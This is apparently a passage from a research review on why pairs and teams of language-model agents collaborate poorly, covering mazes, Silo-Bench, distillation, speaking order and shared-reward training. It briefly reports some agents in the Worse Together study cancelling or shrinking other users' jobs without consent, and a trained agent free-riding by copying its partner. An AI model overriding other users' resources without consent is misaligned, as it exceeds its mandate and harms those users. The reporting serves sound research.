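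The models in the image-selection games lost accuracy mostly by stopping too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro had up to 16 turns to identify a photograph but used fewer than four on average, although the prompt told the guesser to ask for clarification when unsure. In one failed run between two Qwen-VL8B agents, one described the target as a "black and white geometric pattern with diagonal stripes", and the other immediately chose an image. The second agent had several similar patterns to choose from and could have asked what else the pattern contained. The agents said too little, and the listener contributed to that as much as the speaker did.

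The name game was the one clear exception, but even there the improvement had little to do with good conversation. Players tended to propose one person per turn until they found a match, so extra turns gave them more guesses. A program that proposed people at random did better over 16 turns than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

In chess, the difficulty was choosing what to say. The number of pieces on the board never increases, so comparing the counts nearly always reveals which position came first, and a count fits into a very short message. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to find this strategy. Other models tended to list apparently random parts of the position.

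Eisenstein and colleagues found little support for two other explanations: that agents give in too easily, and that they waste their limited tokens on empty words. In chess games with eight turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 95% of the time when one player accepted the other's early suggestion, compared with 91% of the time across all games, so the suggestions it accepted were mostly good. The models' messages also contained a higher proportion of informative words than human conversation does, and models with a higher proportion were no more successful.

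People playing a similar photograph game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models. They used about 60 words per conversation between them, in five or six short turns. The comparison is loose because the people spoke instead of typing, had no length limit and chose among more photographs, but never had to consider that no photograph might match. The models wrote fewer than 50 tokens per player in nearly every setting, and a token is often only part of a word, so the conversations may have been closer in length than these figures suggest. Still, the people got better results without saying much, which again suggests that knowing what to say and ask matters more than how much is said.

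### Information received but not combined

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that agents fail to use what they are told. It splits the data for each of 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents, who decide what to send and to whom. The easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, need only a summary from each agent. The hardest, such as sorting a list spread across the group, may require every agent to hear from every other. The models tested were DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, all of which anyone can download.

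Even two agents did worse than one with all the data. For GPT-OSS-120B, success fell from 97% to 82% on the easiest problems and from 80% to 41% on the hardest. No group of 50 or more agents solved any of the hardest problems. Yet the agents often organised themselves sensibly. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, the most efficient arrangement, without being told to.

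Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate competently but reason poorly about what they receive. They base this partly on the difference between two scores. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88% but a success rate of only 62%, which they take to mean that the agents had nearly all the information but failed to combine it. The difference doesn't establish this, because the partial score on these problems is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the right one, while a run succeeds only if every agent has exactly the right answer. If nine agents out of ten are right and the tenth never received a crucial message, the partial score is 90%, but the run still fails because that agent lacked information.

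Their analysis of about 300 runs, half of them successful, is more informative. In 37% of the runs, an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough of the others. In one run, an agent answered after contacting only 28 agents in a group of 100. In 30%, the agents ended with different answers. In 29%, an agent received all the data but still calculated the wrong result, sometimes off by one. The categories overlap because a run can go wrong in several ways.

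Only the calculation errors are clear cases of an agent having the information it needed and failing to use it. More often, agents answered too early, and they lacked information because they hadn't waited or asked for it. Some of the calculation errors might have occurred without any conversation, because single agents with all the data made mistakes too. The results show that both failures are common in these three models, but they don't support the conclusion that the agents communicate well and fail because of poor reasoning.

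Silo-Bench and the group-decision study by Li and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their tasks are hard in different ways. In Silo-Bench's computing problems, an agent knows that it needs all the data and that its partners hold the rest, so the need to ask is obvious and more of the difficulty is in the calculation. In the group decisions, the reasoning is easy once the agents have shared the facts, and the hard part is realising that there is something to ask about.

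### An experiment that would separate the two failures

These experiments mostly use complete conversations, in which each agent both writes and reads. When a pair fails, it is hard to tell whether the agents wrote poor messages or made poor use of the ones they received, especially since an agent that asks good questions also gets better answers. A cleaner test would replace one side of the exchange at a time.

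In the mazes, a simple program could serve as an ideal writer by listing every cell it can see in an unambiguous notation. A very good solver, perhaps gpt-5, could serve as a reliable reader. The reading agent would submit a whole route instead of agreeing on one move at a time, so that losing track of the marker wouldn't affect the result.

| Who writes | Who reads and plans the route | What success would measure |
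|---|---|---|
| The model | A copy of the model | How an ordinary pair does |
| The program | The model | Whether the model can use complete and clear information |
| The model | The reliable solver | Whether the model's messages contain enough |
| The program | The reliable solver | Whether the set-up works, which should give almost 100% |

Pairs of gpt-4.1-mini agents almost always failed in the original mazes. If they solved most of those mazes when the program wrote their messages, their main problem would be the messages they write themselves. If they still solved almost none, better messages alone wouldn't help.

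A second version of the program should answer any question truthfully but offer no information unasked. A model that succeeds with the version that volunteers information and fails with this one can use information but doesn't ask for it. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange in a similar way, but their agents, unlike agents in a maze, had some reason to withhold information. Chu and Shen had a program forward the specifications in the connector task, which needed far less reasoning than a maze.

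CooperBench would allow a similar test with real code. One agent could finish its feature first, and its partner could then start work with either the first agent's messages or a full copy of its changes. If the partner succeeds only with the full copy, the messages left out something it needed. If it fails in both cases but can build its own feature when working alone, it isn't using the information it was given.

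## Whether distilled models communicate worse, and why

Davidson and colleagues label 12 models in the maze experiment as distilled, based on public information, including gpt-4.1-mini, which tended not to share its half of the maze. They write that the collaboration gap is especially severe in distilled models. This would be a problem for anyone planning to build systems from many small, cheap agents, as some researchers recommend.

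### The scores

The main examples come from two families of models, one from OpenAI and one from Google:

| Two copies of | Labelled as distilled | Weighted outcome | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | no | 0.99 | 97% |
| gpt-5-mini | yes | 0.86 | 67% |
| gpt-5-nano | yes | 0.38 | 5% |
| gemini-2.5-pro | no | 0.84 | 74% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | yes | 0.76 | 64% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | yes | 0.36 | 4% |

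When paired with copies of themselves, gpt-5-nano and gemini-2.5-flash-lite almost never reached the goal. But gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash are also distilled, and their pairs solved about two-thirds of the mazes. Gpt-5-mini did about as well as o3, which is not labeled as distilled. A distilled model can evidently work well with a copy of itself, at least on mazes of this size.

The claim is about a drop from solo performance, so the solo baselines matter too. Gpt-5 lost almost nothing when it worked with a copy of itself, while gpt-4.1-mini could solve the mazes alone but almost always failed in a pair. For most other models, Davidson and colleagues plot the solo scores without listing the figures. When they single out gpt-5-nano and gemini-2.5-flash-lite, they compare pairs of each model with pairs of the flagship model, so some of the difference could arise because the small models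 are worse at mazes. They don't report testing whether distilled models as a group fall further below their solo baselines than other models do.

The smallest models may be near the limit of their ability even when they work alone. The distilled gpt-4.1-nano, working alone with the whole map, did steadily worse as Davidson and colleagues added walls to the mazes, although this test used only about 30 runs per setting. By contrast, the newer GPT-5.4-nano did well alone in Shi and colleagues' experiment but failed almost completely with unrestricted messages. Shi and colleagues don't say whether it is distilled.

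### Rare habits that a student might not learn

Davidson and colleagues suggest that distillation may lose more than the teacher's rarely used knowledge. The student could plausibly also fail to learn to set up a shared notation. The teacher may do this whenever a task calls for it, but the student sees this only if the training prompts include such tasks. Most prompts probably involve a single user who wants an answer, although developers rarely publish the mix of prompts they use.

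Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 involves a partner with private information, and the teacher opens 90% of its replies to these prompts by explaining its notation, while the student never does. The student's penalty on these prompts under the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, but it averages only 0.0023 over all prompts. The student could make up for this by matching the teacher very slightly better on the other 999. A small model that can't match its teacher everywhere would therefore gain little from learning to explain its notation.

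The choice of divergence can also affect how well a distilled model communicates. *UOPD* (2026), a paper on distilling agents, describes the reverse version as "mode-seeking", meaning it favours a student that copies the teacher's most common behaviour. If the teacher explains its notation in only 5% of replies, a student that never does so receives a penalty of just log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. The forward version, which swaps teacher and student in the formula, would give the same student an infinite penalty.

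Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by adding conversations between agents to the distillation prompts and measuring how pairs perform. More general evidence about what distillation loses is mixed. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied distillation during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its distilled students gained on some benchmarks and lost on others. We can't infer from these scores how distillation affects conversation.

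### Mistakes that build up over a conversation

A student may also be unprepared for its own mistakes. If it learns from conversations that the teacher wrote, every reply it imitates follows messages of the teacher's quality. In a live conversation, its replies follow its own earlier messages, which may contain errors such as a wall in the wrong place. The student has had little practice at recovering from such errors, so its next message is more likely to contain another. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use "exposure bias". The problem could be worse in a homogeneous pair, because the partner is prone to the same mistakes and each agent builds on what the other has written.

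Developers can reduce exposure bias with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher judges text that the student produced (*TurnOPD*, 2026). *UOPD* describes this as the dominant form of distillation, so exposure bias may be less of a problem in recent models. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained gpt-5-nano.

On-policy distillation still has trouble with long runs. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) measured the teacher's perplexity on the student's text, which is higher when the teacher assigns the tokens lower probability. Perplexity grew steadily over a run, and longer training didn't fix this. The paper's remedy is to have the teacher write some turns early in training and gradually leave more to the student. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) describes how the trouble can start with an early mistake, which changes what the agent sees next and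 can lead it into situations where the teacher's guidance is less reliable.

This explanation has more evidence than the one about rare habits, but the evidence comes from agents that act on an environment, for example by using tools, rather than agents that talk to a partner. Higher perplexity also doesn't always mean failure, because a student can write something its teacher wouldn't and still be right.

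Mistakes also build up in undistilled models. Because small differences in accuracy compound over a whole maze, a modest loss of general ability, whatever its cause, could look like a collapse in communication.

### Keeping track of a partner

A small model may have less capacity to follow what its partner knows. An agent in the maze has to track both half-maps, the marker's position, and the notation, and also notice when its partner has misunderstood something.

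The annotated transcripts hint that weak models miss misunderstandings. Davidson and colleagues put gpt-5-nano, gpt-4.1-mini, gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude Haiku 3.5 in their weakest group. When one of these models opened the conversation, the odds of any disagreement were about 31% lower than when a medium-strength model did, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance. These models' pairs also did badly, so the agents more likely overlooked errors than made few of them.

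A better partner can make up for some of this. Gpt-5-nano averaged 0.73 with gpt-5 even when it spoke first, compared with 0.38 with its own copy. It could take part in a successful conversation, though gpt-5 may have been mostly responsible for the success.

If capacity is the problem, distillation isn't needed to explain it. A small model that learned without a teacher would have the same difficulty.

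### Distilled or just small

Developers usually distil a model to get a smaller one, so the scores in the table can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Results from other families suggest that size, or general strength, accounts for much of the difference. Davidson and colleagues label all three Claude models in the experiment as undistilled, yet their pairs' scores fall about as far as those of the Gemini models, from 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.41 for Claude Haiku 3.5. Pairs of Haiku 3.5 solved 1% of the mazes. Cohere's command-r, also labelled as undistilled, averaged 0.20 and solved none, but this is a lower bound because it tended to announce success too early.

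Grok-3-mini is better evidence for the claim about distillation. xAI reportedly designed it as a small model instead of distilling it from a larger one, and its pairs averaged 0.90, well above the average for pairs of the larger grok-3. So a smaller model can be a very good partner. But gpt-5-mini, which is labelled as distilled, came close with 0.86, and one model isn't enough to establish the claim.

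Davidson and colleagues list exact pair scores for 18 models. The six distilled models average 0.49 and the other twelve average 0.65. With so few models, a gap this large could easily be due to chance, and it may also partly reflect differences in model size.

The labels are uncertain as well. Davidson and colleagues mark three of the undistilled models as doubtful, including Claude Haiku 3.5 and grok-3-mini. If Haiku 3.5 is distilled, its poor score would support the claim that distilled models communicate worse, but if grok-3-mini is, the best example of a small undistilled model would become a counterexample. A flagship model can also be distilled, as DeepSeek's unified model was, so a yes-or-no label leaves out a good deal.

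A fair test would train two copies of the same small, untrained model on the same texts. One copy would learn to predict the actual next token, and the other would learn to match a teacher's probabilities for it. Researchers would then test each model alone with both half-maps, and in a pair with a copy of itself. If the distilled model fell further below its solo baseline when paired, neither size nor data could explain the difference. Researchers could then add conversations between agents to the texts to see whether the student had been missing rare habits. They could also have the student write the texts for the teacher to score, to see how much exposure bias contributes. No one appears to have published this comparison.

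### Small models in other tasks

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several smaller models on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. The agents worked in teams of 3 to 20, each with different skills and belongings, and could co-ordinate only by chat. In one task, miners had to dig up ore and coal, a smelter had to turn them into iron bars, and smiths had to forge the bars into weapons. Each agent could do one thing per round, so sending a message used up a turn.

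| Model | Tasks completed | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 7.5 |

DeepSeek R1-70B teams sent their first message in round 5 on average, while the other teams began in round 1 or 2. GPT-5 Mini chatted too much, spending 26% of its actions on chat in the tasks it failed. Even Gemini 3 Flash had trouble keeping track of its partners. Outdated or redundant messages were the largest group of communication errors in its transcripts, at about 38%. For example, one agent asked whether its partner had the sticks for a staff that the team's wizard had already made.

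R1-70B is probably the model that DeepSeek made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the outputs of the full-size R1. If so, its late and infrequent messages fit the idea that distillation harms communication. But Shu and colleagues didn't test the full-size R1, so we can't tell whether it would have communicated better. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because the smaller Muse-Glimmer-30B completed 38% of the tasks.

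Only Gemini 3 Flash had a solo baseline. A single agent with every role and item completed 28.6% of the tasks, far fewer than a team did, perhaps because a team can do several things in each round. These tasks therefore don't measure the collaboration gap, and the other models' low scores may reflect poor play as much as poor communication.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*. They used Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B to orchestrate three sub-agents: one that searched the web, one that wrote and ran code, and one that read files. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, this system got 23.0% right, the same as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B using the tools itself. Shrinking the sub-agents from 8 billion parameters to 1.7 billion made no difference as long as the orchestrator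 reasoned before acting. When it didn't, the smaller sub-agents lowered the score from 12.7% to 7.9%.

Alibaba distilled the smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones, so distilled models can evidently do useful work in a team like this. But the set-up requires little communication. A sub-agent receives one description of its job, replies once and never talks to the other sub-agents, so it doesn't have to agree on a notation or recover from a misunderstanding several messages later.

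The sub-agents also contributed less than the comparison with the larger model suggests. Qwen3-8B got 21.8% on GAIA when it reasoned and used the tools itself, so adding sub-agents produced two more correct answers out of 165. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the small system beat Qwen3-32B by 55% to 45%. But its orchestrator, once allowed to reason, solved these problems without calling on the sub-agents, so collaboration can't account for the lead.

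## Whether prompting, speaking order and rules close the gap

Developers can try to help a pair of agents without retraining either model by choosing which one speaks first, adding instructions to the prompt, or building rules into the system that carries the messages. They can also correct the agents' stated probabilities, as Shi and colleagues did. If such a remedy closes most of the gap, the models probably had much of the ability they needed, unless the remedy did the difficult part for them.

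### Who speaks first

In the mazes, pairs of different models often did better when the stronger one opened the conversation. O3 and gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did, and the share of mazes they solved fell from 52% to 31%. Davidson and colleagues tested many such pairs, including these:

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger opens | Weaker opens | Two of the stronger | Two of the weaker |
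|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| grok-3-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| gpt-5-mini | gpt-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| o3 | gpt-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| grok-3 | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Speaking order made no difference to o3 and gpt-4.1. Gemini-2.5-pro, which tends to write short messages, did no better when it spoke first than when it spoke second. Having a strong model speak first probably helps only if its first message contains information its partner can use.

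A mixed pair seldom did better than two copies of its stronger member. Davidson and colleagues find this surprising, because o3 could have vetoed every bad move that gpt-4.1-mini proposed. But o3 had to recognise a bad move to veto it, and it couldn't see half the cells. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 0.86 with gemini-2.5-flash opening, compared with 0.76 for two copies of gemini-2.5-flash and 0.48 for two copies of Sonnet 4. The grading program failed to follow some runs between two copies of Sonnet 4, so the 0.48 may understate how good a partner Sonnet 4 is.

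A pair can score lower than its weaker member does with a copy of itself. Grok-3 and gpt-4.1-mini each averaged about 0.4 with a copy of themselves, but when they were paired and gpt-4.1-mini opened, they scored only 0.16 and solved no mazes. Davidson and colleagues suggest that models may collaborate better with models from their own family. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite gained nothing from working with gpt-4.1 but did much better with gemini-2.5-flash. However, gemini-2.5-flash is also a better partner than gpt-4.1 in general, so family may have had little to do with the difference.

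### Copying the first speaker

Davidson and colleagues attribute the effect of speaking order to imitation. In the conversation where o3 spoke after gpt-4.1-mini, o3 shared less than usual and planned only the next few steps. When o3 spoke first, gpt-4.1-mini adopted its conventions. The Glasgow students copied each other similarly. Copying helps two speakers settle on a notation quickly, but it can also spread the habit of sharing too little.

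The evidence for imitation comes from a few printed conversations, and speaking order could matter even if neither model copied the other. If o3 opens by sharing its half of the map, gpt-4.1-mini can plan with both halves from its first reply. If gpt-4.1-mini opens without sharing its half, the pair may agree on a move before either agent has received the other's half.

An analysis of disagreements was also inconclusive. When agents disagreed, the odds that the dispute was about facts, such as whether a cell was a wall, were about 41% lower if a strong model had spoken first than if a medium-strength one had. Davidson and colleagues suggest that strong openers leave less room for confusion. But the odds were also about 40% lower with weak openers, perhaps because weak models are less inclined to object.

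### Relay inference

If the first message matters so much, a developer might pay for a strong model only at the start. Davidson and colleagues call this relay inference. They have in mind a company whose agent must work with another company's agent, which may run on a cheap model. They tested it as follows:

1. O3 and a weaker model begin a maze together, with o3 speaking first.
2. The experimenters stop the conversation after 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns and freeze what the agents have written. By then o3 has sent one, two, three or four messages.
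3. A second copy of the weaker model takes o3's place and continues from the frozen conversation.
4. The two copies of the weaker model finish the maze.

They also tried the reverse, in which two copies of the weaker model began and o3 replaced one of them after the same number of turns. The weaker models were gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. They ran each combination of models and swap point at least 100 times.

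A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weaker models. o3 helped less the later it joined the conversation. Davidson and colleagues think it was probably copying the weaker models' style. Some runs may also have been impossible to recover when o3 joined, since a pair could already have stepped into a wall by the eighth turn.

Whether the relay brings out a latent skill depends on how much of the co-ordination o3 leaves to the weaker model. O3 sees only half the map, so it can't give away the whole route. But it describes that half in detail in its opening message, and its partner can combine the description with its own map, much as it would when working alone with both halves. Davidson and colleagues write that o3's message reduces co-ordination to "instruction-following" for the weaker model.

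The results therefore show that the weaker models can make good use of a clear opening. They also have to keep track of the marker and agree on moves after o3 leaves, so they have some of the skills that collaboration requires. But o3 decided what to share and how to describe it, and the test does not show that gpt-4.1-mini could have done this itself.

To help determine whether gpt-4.1-mini lacks the skill to open a conversation well or only needs a reminder, experimenters could tell it how to start. The instructions would be to list its cells, state which corner it counts from and whether the row comes first, and ask for the cells it can't see. If it then did as well as it does after o3's opening, it needed only the reminder. Davidson and colleagues report no such test. In the puzzles of Sun and colleagues, added instructions closed part of the gap, which suggests that a reminder would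 help, though perhaps not as much as o3 does.

The relay works only if the company's agent speaks first and the company is willing to show its private information to the stronger model. Even then, on a long task, the weaker model would eventually have to decide for itself what its partner needs to know.

### Telling programming agents to plan

Instructions cost less than a stronger model, but they haven't closed the gap for programming agents. The gap remained in CooperBench even with the benefit of a refined prompt. Khatua and colleagues wanted to measure the models' own ability to cooperate, so they left it to others to compare ways to improve it.

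Runs that began with a plan had a lower rate of merge conflicts (29% compared with 51%), but planning may not be the cause. The agents chose whether to begin with a plan, and they may have done so more often on tasks that were easy to divide. Suppose easy tasks end in conflict 20% of the time and hard ones 60%, whether or not the agents plan. If 78% of the runs with a plan and 22% of the runs without one were on easy tasks, the conflict rates would be 29% and 51% even though planning had no effect.

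Stronger models may also be more likely to plan, and they may avoid conflicts for other reasons. An agent that plans only because the prompt demands it might plan poorly or ignore the plan later. The agents in *CollabSim* similarly reduced theories of collaboration to politeness.

The CooperBench runs with and without messages showed that agents can avoid a merge conflict and still fail the task. A proper test would randomly assign the instruction to plan and count the tasks that passed, which is the result developers care about.

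### One agent for each user

Agents may also serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study done as part of Anthropic's fellows programme, compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users had no built-in common goal, but they all drew on the same limited resource.

There were four environments. In the first, researchers shared a budget of tokens for overnight jobs. In the second, programmers shared the machines that test code before a release. In the third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and in the fourth, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. The models included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and these are their average scores:

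| Environment | What the score measures | One agent for everyone (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent per user, with messages (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
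| Group order or trip | Runs that honoured one user's special request | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

Without messages, the token-budget teams did even worse, with 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81% compared with 69.5% on the same runs). Those agents could still leave each other notes on patients' records.

### Leaders and priorities

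The token-budget teams needed someone to decide which jobs to drop. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. One researcher needed her results for a launch review on Monday, while another wrote that Friday would be fine for hers. Yet many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

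Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Scores rose at every team size, whether the leader controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. When they told the leader to rank jobs strictly by value for the tokens used, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent that served everyone, but teams of sixteen did not.

A leader was less useful in the code-release environment. In the hardest scenario, four changes needed 130 minutes on a single test machine, and only 105 minutes remained. Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies there:

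| What the agents had | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 65% | 55% |
| A leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| A stated order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| The order, and an instruction to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| A leader and the order | 45% | 67% |
| A leader, the order, and a first message dropping the last change | 95% | 96% |
| One agent for everyone | 79% | 79% |

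A leader without guidance made the results worse. Opus 5 agents did best when they just knew the order, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to give up on the last change. The differences between the better remedies may not mean much, since most were tested in only four or five runs in this scenario.

In its study of groups of Claude models, Anthropic observes that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle as peers with "no clear hierarchy". Adding a leader did not always help. Appointing a chief executive made little difference to the groups that built a fantasy game, and the unguided leader in the code-release test did harm. The leader of the token-budget teams, by contrast, was always told to put the tokens where they would do the most good. A clear decision about what mattered most may have helped more than having someone in charge.

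### Rules for the clinic

The clinic is more like the mazes because agents sometimes had to combine facts. In one case, a man taking the blood thinner warfarin rings to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter later rings a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. Each call sounds routine, but together they mean that he needs the test today. The clinic is full, so an agent has to move someone else's routine appointment.

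Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to send an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on what it heard about a patient from another caller, and to book the visit before ending the call. With these three rules, success rose from about 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent in both cases.

The two models seem to have needed different rules. In 80% of the cases where facts arrived in separate calls and Opus 5 agents missed an urgent patient, one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. All three sets of rules that Paliskara and colleagues tried told agents to insist on a visit that day, and they worked about equally well for Opus 5. When Sonnet 5 agents missed an urgent patient under the same conditions, one agent had all the facts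 in only 47% of cases. Sonnet 5 reached 92% with the rule about acting on what other callers say and 83% when a different rule replaced it.

Opus 5 improved mainly because of a clearer policy on urgent patients, while Sonnet 5 also benefited from a rule that helped it use information from other people's calls.

### Making agents read their messages

The group orders failed partly because agents didn't read their messages in time. In one scenario, the special request came from a man with coeliac disease, who wanted two plain side dishes so that the others could spend more of the shared budget. Across all the scenarios and four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but the request had reached its input before it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Messages arrived as new turns, so an agent could order while some were still waiting.

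Paliskara and colleagues changed the ordering system so that an agent couldn't check out with unread messages. They then reran orders that had failed:

| Change to the system | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and approval from each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

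Many failed runs succeed on a second attempt without any remedy, so the first row is the baseline. Compared with that baseline, forcing agents to read their messages helped a good deal, while appointing a leader made no difference.

Written rules were less reliable than rules the system enforced. In a separate set of runs, Paliskara and colleagues told agents not to check out until everyone had something in the order, and not to change another user's items before hearing from that user's agent. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 58% of runs, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5 teams in 61%, up from 37%. Both rates remained well below the single agent's. Over 90% of harmful edits to another user's items still came before any message from that user's agent.

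This is good evidence for the channel view, because the same models did better once the system made them read what it had already delivered. But the channel view isn't the whole explanation, because even when the request was in the ordering agent's input, the agent's order met it only 56% to 68% of the time.

### Comparing like with like

Some of these teams beat the single agent, but the comparison favours them because they had instructions it lacked. The single agent at the clinic never received the three new rules. In the code-release test, it was told to merge the most valuable set of changes, but it didn't know the stated order of priority. In the token-budget test, it was told only to do its best for everyone, while the leader was told to avoid an equal split and seek the greatest value. Paliskara and colleagues don't report giving the single agent the same instructions, which might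 have helped it too. The remedies clearly improved the teams, but we can't tell how much of the gap they would close if both sides had the same instructions.

The agents' aims could also conflict, unlike those of two agents moving one marker through a maze. An agent that protected its own user's jobs may have served that user well, even if the group did worse. GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. Opus 5 never did this. A leader or a stated order of priority can settle such a conflict, but it wouldn't help two agents agree on whether the row or the column comes first in a coordinate.

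Instructions may matter less when agents bargain for different people. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books for the company's employees after a short chat with each one. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. The agents traded well, and the markets fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about what the employees liked to read.

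## Whether training can close the gap

Training changes the models themselves, so it might help where a better prompt doesn't. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the outputs of its successful attempts more likely. The simplest way to apply this to a pair of agents is to let them talk, check their final answer and give both the same reward. If the answer depends on private information, the agents may learn to share it, but a shared reward gives each agent little evidence about whether its own messages were good.

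### One bit of private information

As an illustration, suppose a speaker sees a bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a listener has to name it. The speaker's message matches the bit with probability s. The listener follows the message with probability l and otherwise names the opposite bit. They succeed if both do their part correctly or if both make a mistake:

```
success = s·l + (1 − s)·(1 − l)
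```

| | Listener ignores messages (l = 0.5) | l = 0.6 | l = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.6 | 50% | 52% | 58% |
| s = 0.9 | 50% | 58% | 82% |

An improvement in s raises the success rate by 2l − 1 times that improvement. When l is 0.5, this factor is zero, so the speaker gains nothing by being clearer. Raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 6 percentage points with a poor listener (l = 0.6) and 24 with a good one (l = 0.9). Likewise, the listener gains little by paying attention to a speaker who is usually unclear. If both agents start out bad, neither gains much by improving before the other does.

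The reward is also noisy. When s and l are both 0.6, 40% of the speaker's correct messages fail because the listener makes a mistake, and about 31% of the successes happen only because both agents made a mistake.

The formula also gives 82% when s and l are both 0.1, because the speaker nearly always sends the wrong bit and the listener nearly always reverses it. This private code works as well as an honest one, but only with a partner who uses it. With a new listener who has l = 0.9, the same speaker would succeed only 18% of the time.

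Language models share a language before this training begins, so they have a better starting point than two agents inventing a code. But an agent that ignores its partner's message, as some did in CooperBench, behaves much like the listener with l = 0.5.

### Credit assignment and free-riding

Credit assignment means working out which agent, or which message, was responsible for a result. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), largely sidesteps the problem. The team attempts the same task several times, and training compares the reward R of each run with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

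```
advantage = (R − μ) / σ
```

Every output in a run gets the same advantage, so training encourages a useless message if the run succeeds and discourages a clear one if the partner misreads it and the run fails. These errors should average out over many runs, because good messages appear more often in successful runs, but this can take a lot of training.

A shared reward also allows free-riding, in which an agent leaves the work to its partner and collects the same reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a team that solved mathematical problems. One agent planned the solution and the other was supposed to carry out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often just summarised or copied the planner's text, and sometimes it wrote nothing.

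Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's text and recording how much the next output changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence shrank during training. The agents' combined accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions against trivial responses raised it to 75.6%, and a new training method that rewarded steps for their influence on later ones raised it to 78.4%.

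Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a detail of the training formula, which divided each run's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run earn the same reward, each turn gets a weight of one half in the first and one quarter in the second. The agents therefore learned to prefer short conversations, in which one of them contributed little. Removing the division helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

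Both agents could see the mathematical problem, so either could do all the work. A shared reward should discourage free-riding in a maze, where silence lowers the reward for both agents, but it wouldn't show which of 30 messages had confused the partner.

One remedy is to estimate what would have happened without an agent's contribution. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared a team's result with its result without one agent. Training with this comparison often improved teams in which one agent thinks about a mathematical problem and the next solves it, but the gains varied across models and datasets. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) cites a more precise method that reruns a conversation without a single message to measure that message's contribution.

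Training signals for individual messages are still rare. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found two works that used them among 84 selected works up to May 2026, and only one of the two estimated what would have happened if the message had not been sent.

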